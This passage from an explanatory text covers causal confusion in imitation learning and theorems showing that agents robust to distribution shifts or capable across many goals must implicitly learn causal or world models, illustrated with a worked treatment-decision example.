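*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method for hiding observations that might mislead a network learning from an expert's demonstrations. The method requires control over the state in which each demonstration starts, but it does not require the expert's reward or further questions to the expert. It may hide more observations than necessary, though varying the starting state reduces this. In two simulated control tasks, the method performed nearly as well as a network from which the researchers had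 removed the misleading observations by hand.

Some later work uses signals about what the human demonstrator was paying attention to. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot can succeed in every demonstration by locating the bowl, but it will fail when someone moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where demonstrators looked to guide the network's attention. It also improved an earlier method that randomly hides whole objects during training. Gaze can help separate the cup from the bowl even if the two are always together in the recordings, though people may also look at things that don't affect their actions.

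### Why robust agents must learn causal models

The driving network fails because it has learned which observations accompany braking in the recordings, but not what causes the expert to brake. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does well after many different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

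They measure performance by regret, the difference in average utility between the agent's policy and the best policy for the same environment. The main assumptions are as follows:

- The agent makes one decision, which affects the utility directly but does not change any of the other variables that determine it. Ordinary prediction is an example.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could use the same policy everywhere and learn nothing.
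- The environment's variables take finitely many values and include all common causes. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent has low regret after every local intervention on these variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable according to its own value, for example by fixing it or swapping "yes" and "no".
- The agent is told which intervention has occurred, but gets no chance to retrain.

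If the agent's regret is always zero, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, for almost all choices of the probabilities and utilities. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model, which may omit very weak arrows and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

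### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

The proof treats the agent as an oracle. An outside observer who knows the utilities describes different interventions to the agent and records what it would decide. The observer can work out the unknown probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision.

Suppose an agent decides, without examining patients, whether to treat them for an infection. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains 3 units of utility if the patient is infected and loses 1 if not. An observer wants to find p, the probability that someone becomes infected after an intervention that exposes them to the germ. The average gain from treating people exposed this way is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

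If p is 0.6, this gain is 1.4 and the agent treats. The observer now describes a mixture in which each patient is exposed with probability m, and otherwise an intervention makes them healthy. The average gain from treatment becomes

1.4m − (1 − m) = 2.4m − 1

so an optimal agent starts treating when m passes 1/2.4, or about 0.42. The observer, who doesn't know p, sees the decision change at this point and can solve (4p − 1)m = 1 − m to get p = 0.6.

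The same procedure can find the probability of infection after an intervention that prevents exposure. If this is 0.1, the two probabilities differ, so exposure affects infection. The full proof repeats such comparisons with all but one variable held fixed, working backwards from the utility through its causes.

An agent with some regret may switch decisions slightly too early or too late. If its regret can reach 0.1, it could switch anywhere between m = 0.375 and m = 0.458, which would put the observer's estimate of p between 0.55 and 0.67.

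### What the theorem implies for ordinary predictors

An ordinary predictor need not meet the theorem's conditions. A model trained at one hospital can be accurate there without having low regret after every possible intervention. The theorem does not imply that standard training produces a causal model, or that a model with high test accuracy contains one.

A stable predictor may not meet the conditions either. When the marker's calibration shifts, the stable blanket's error is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for an agent that knows the new calibration, so its regret is 1/6. Its regret could be much larger after a change in the severity equation. Protecting a predictor against one kind of shift requires far less causal knowledge than performing almost optimally after every shift.

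The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose the data contain only a feature and a label, and are equally compatible with either one causing the other. No training method can then guarantee low regret under all the theorem's shifts, because achieving it would reveal the causal direction, which the data do not determine. Additional assumptions or data from changed environments might determine the direction. Richens and Everitt note that even unlabelled data can help, since an intervention on the label changes the distribution of the feature only if the label affects the feature.

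Richens and Everitt say that an agent has learned a causal model when its policies contain the same information as the model. An observer could extract the model by asking how the agent would act under enough different interventions. The theorem does not show that the network stores the model in a recognisable form or uses it to choose actions. In simulations with two hidden yes-or-no variables, Richens and Everitt recovered approximate models from agents' choices, but real systems have many more variables, and few accept a description of an arbitrary intervention as input.

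### Agents whose actions change the environment

The assumption that a decision leaves the environment unchanged excludes most robots and game-playing systems. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops this assumption. The paper still requires the agent to adapt to distribution shifts, but it allows the agent's decision to affect the utility through other variables, as when a drug affects recovery through its concentration in the blood. It also applies the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state.

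*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distribution shifts with a wide range of goals. The agent acts repeatedly in an environment whose rules stay the same. It can see the whole state and eventually get from any state to any other. If it achieves long sequences of goals nearly as reliably as possible, its policy contains enough information to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

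The proof again relies on the point at which a choice changes. Suppose pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. An observer asks the agent to commit to one of two goals for the next 100 presses, seeing the light at most k times or seeing it more than k times. A capable agent picks the more likely goal, so the observer can estimate how often the button works from the value of k at which the agent switches. Longer sequences of presses give more accurate estimates. An agent that only has to achieve immediate goals need not have learned these probabilities.

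The result is a model of what the agent's actions do, which is less than a full causal graph. It doesn't have to show how the variables in a state affect one another, or what would happen if someone changed the rules.

An agent that sees the whole state also doesn't need memory. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the current view looks the same as an empty street, so a driver needs to remember seeing the pedestrian a moment ago. But a network that learns from past frames so that it can remember the pedestrian can also learn to repeat its last action, which can bring back causal confusion.
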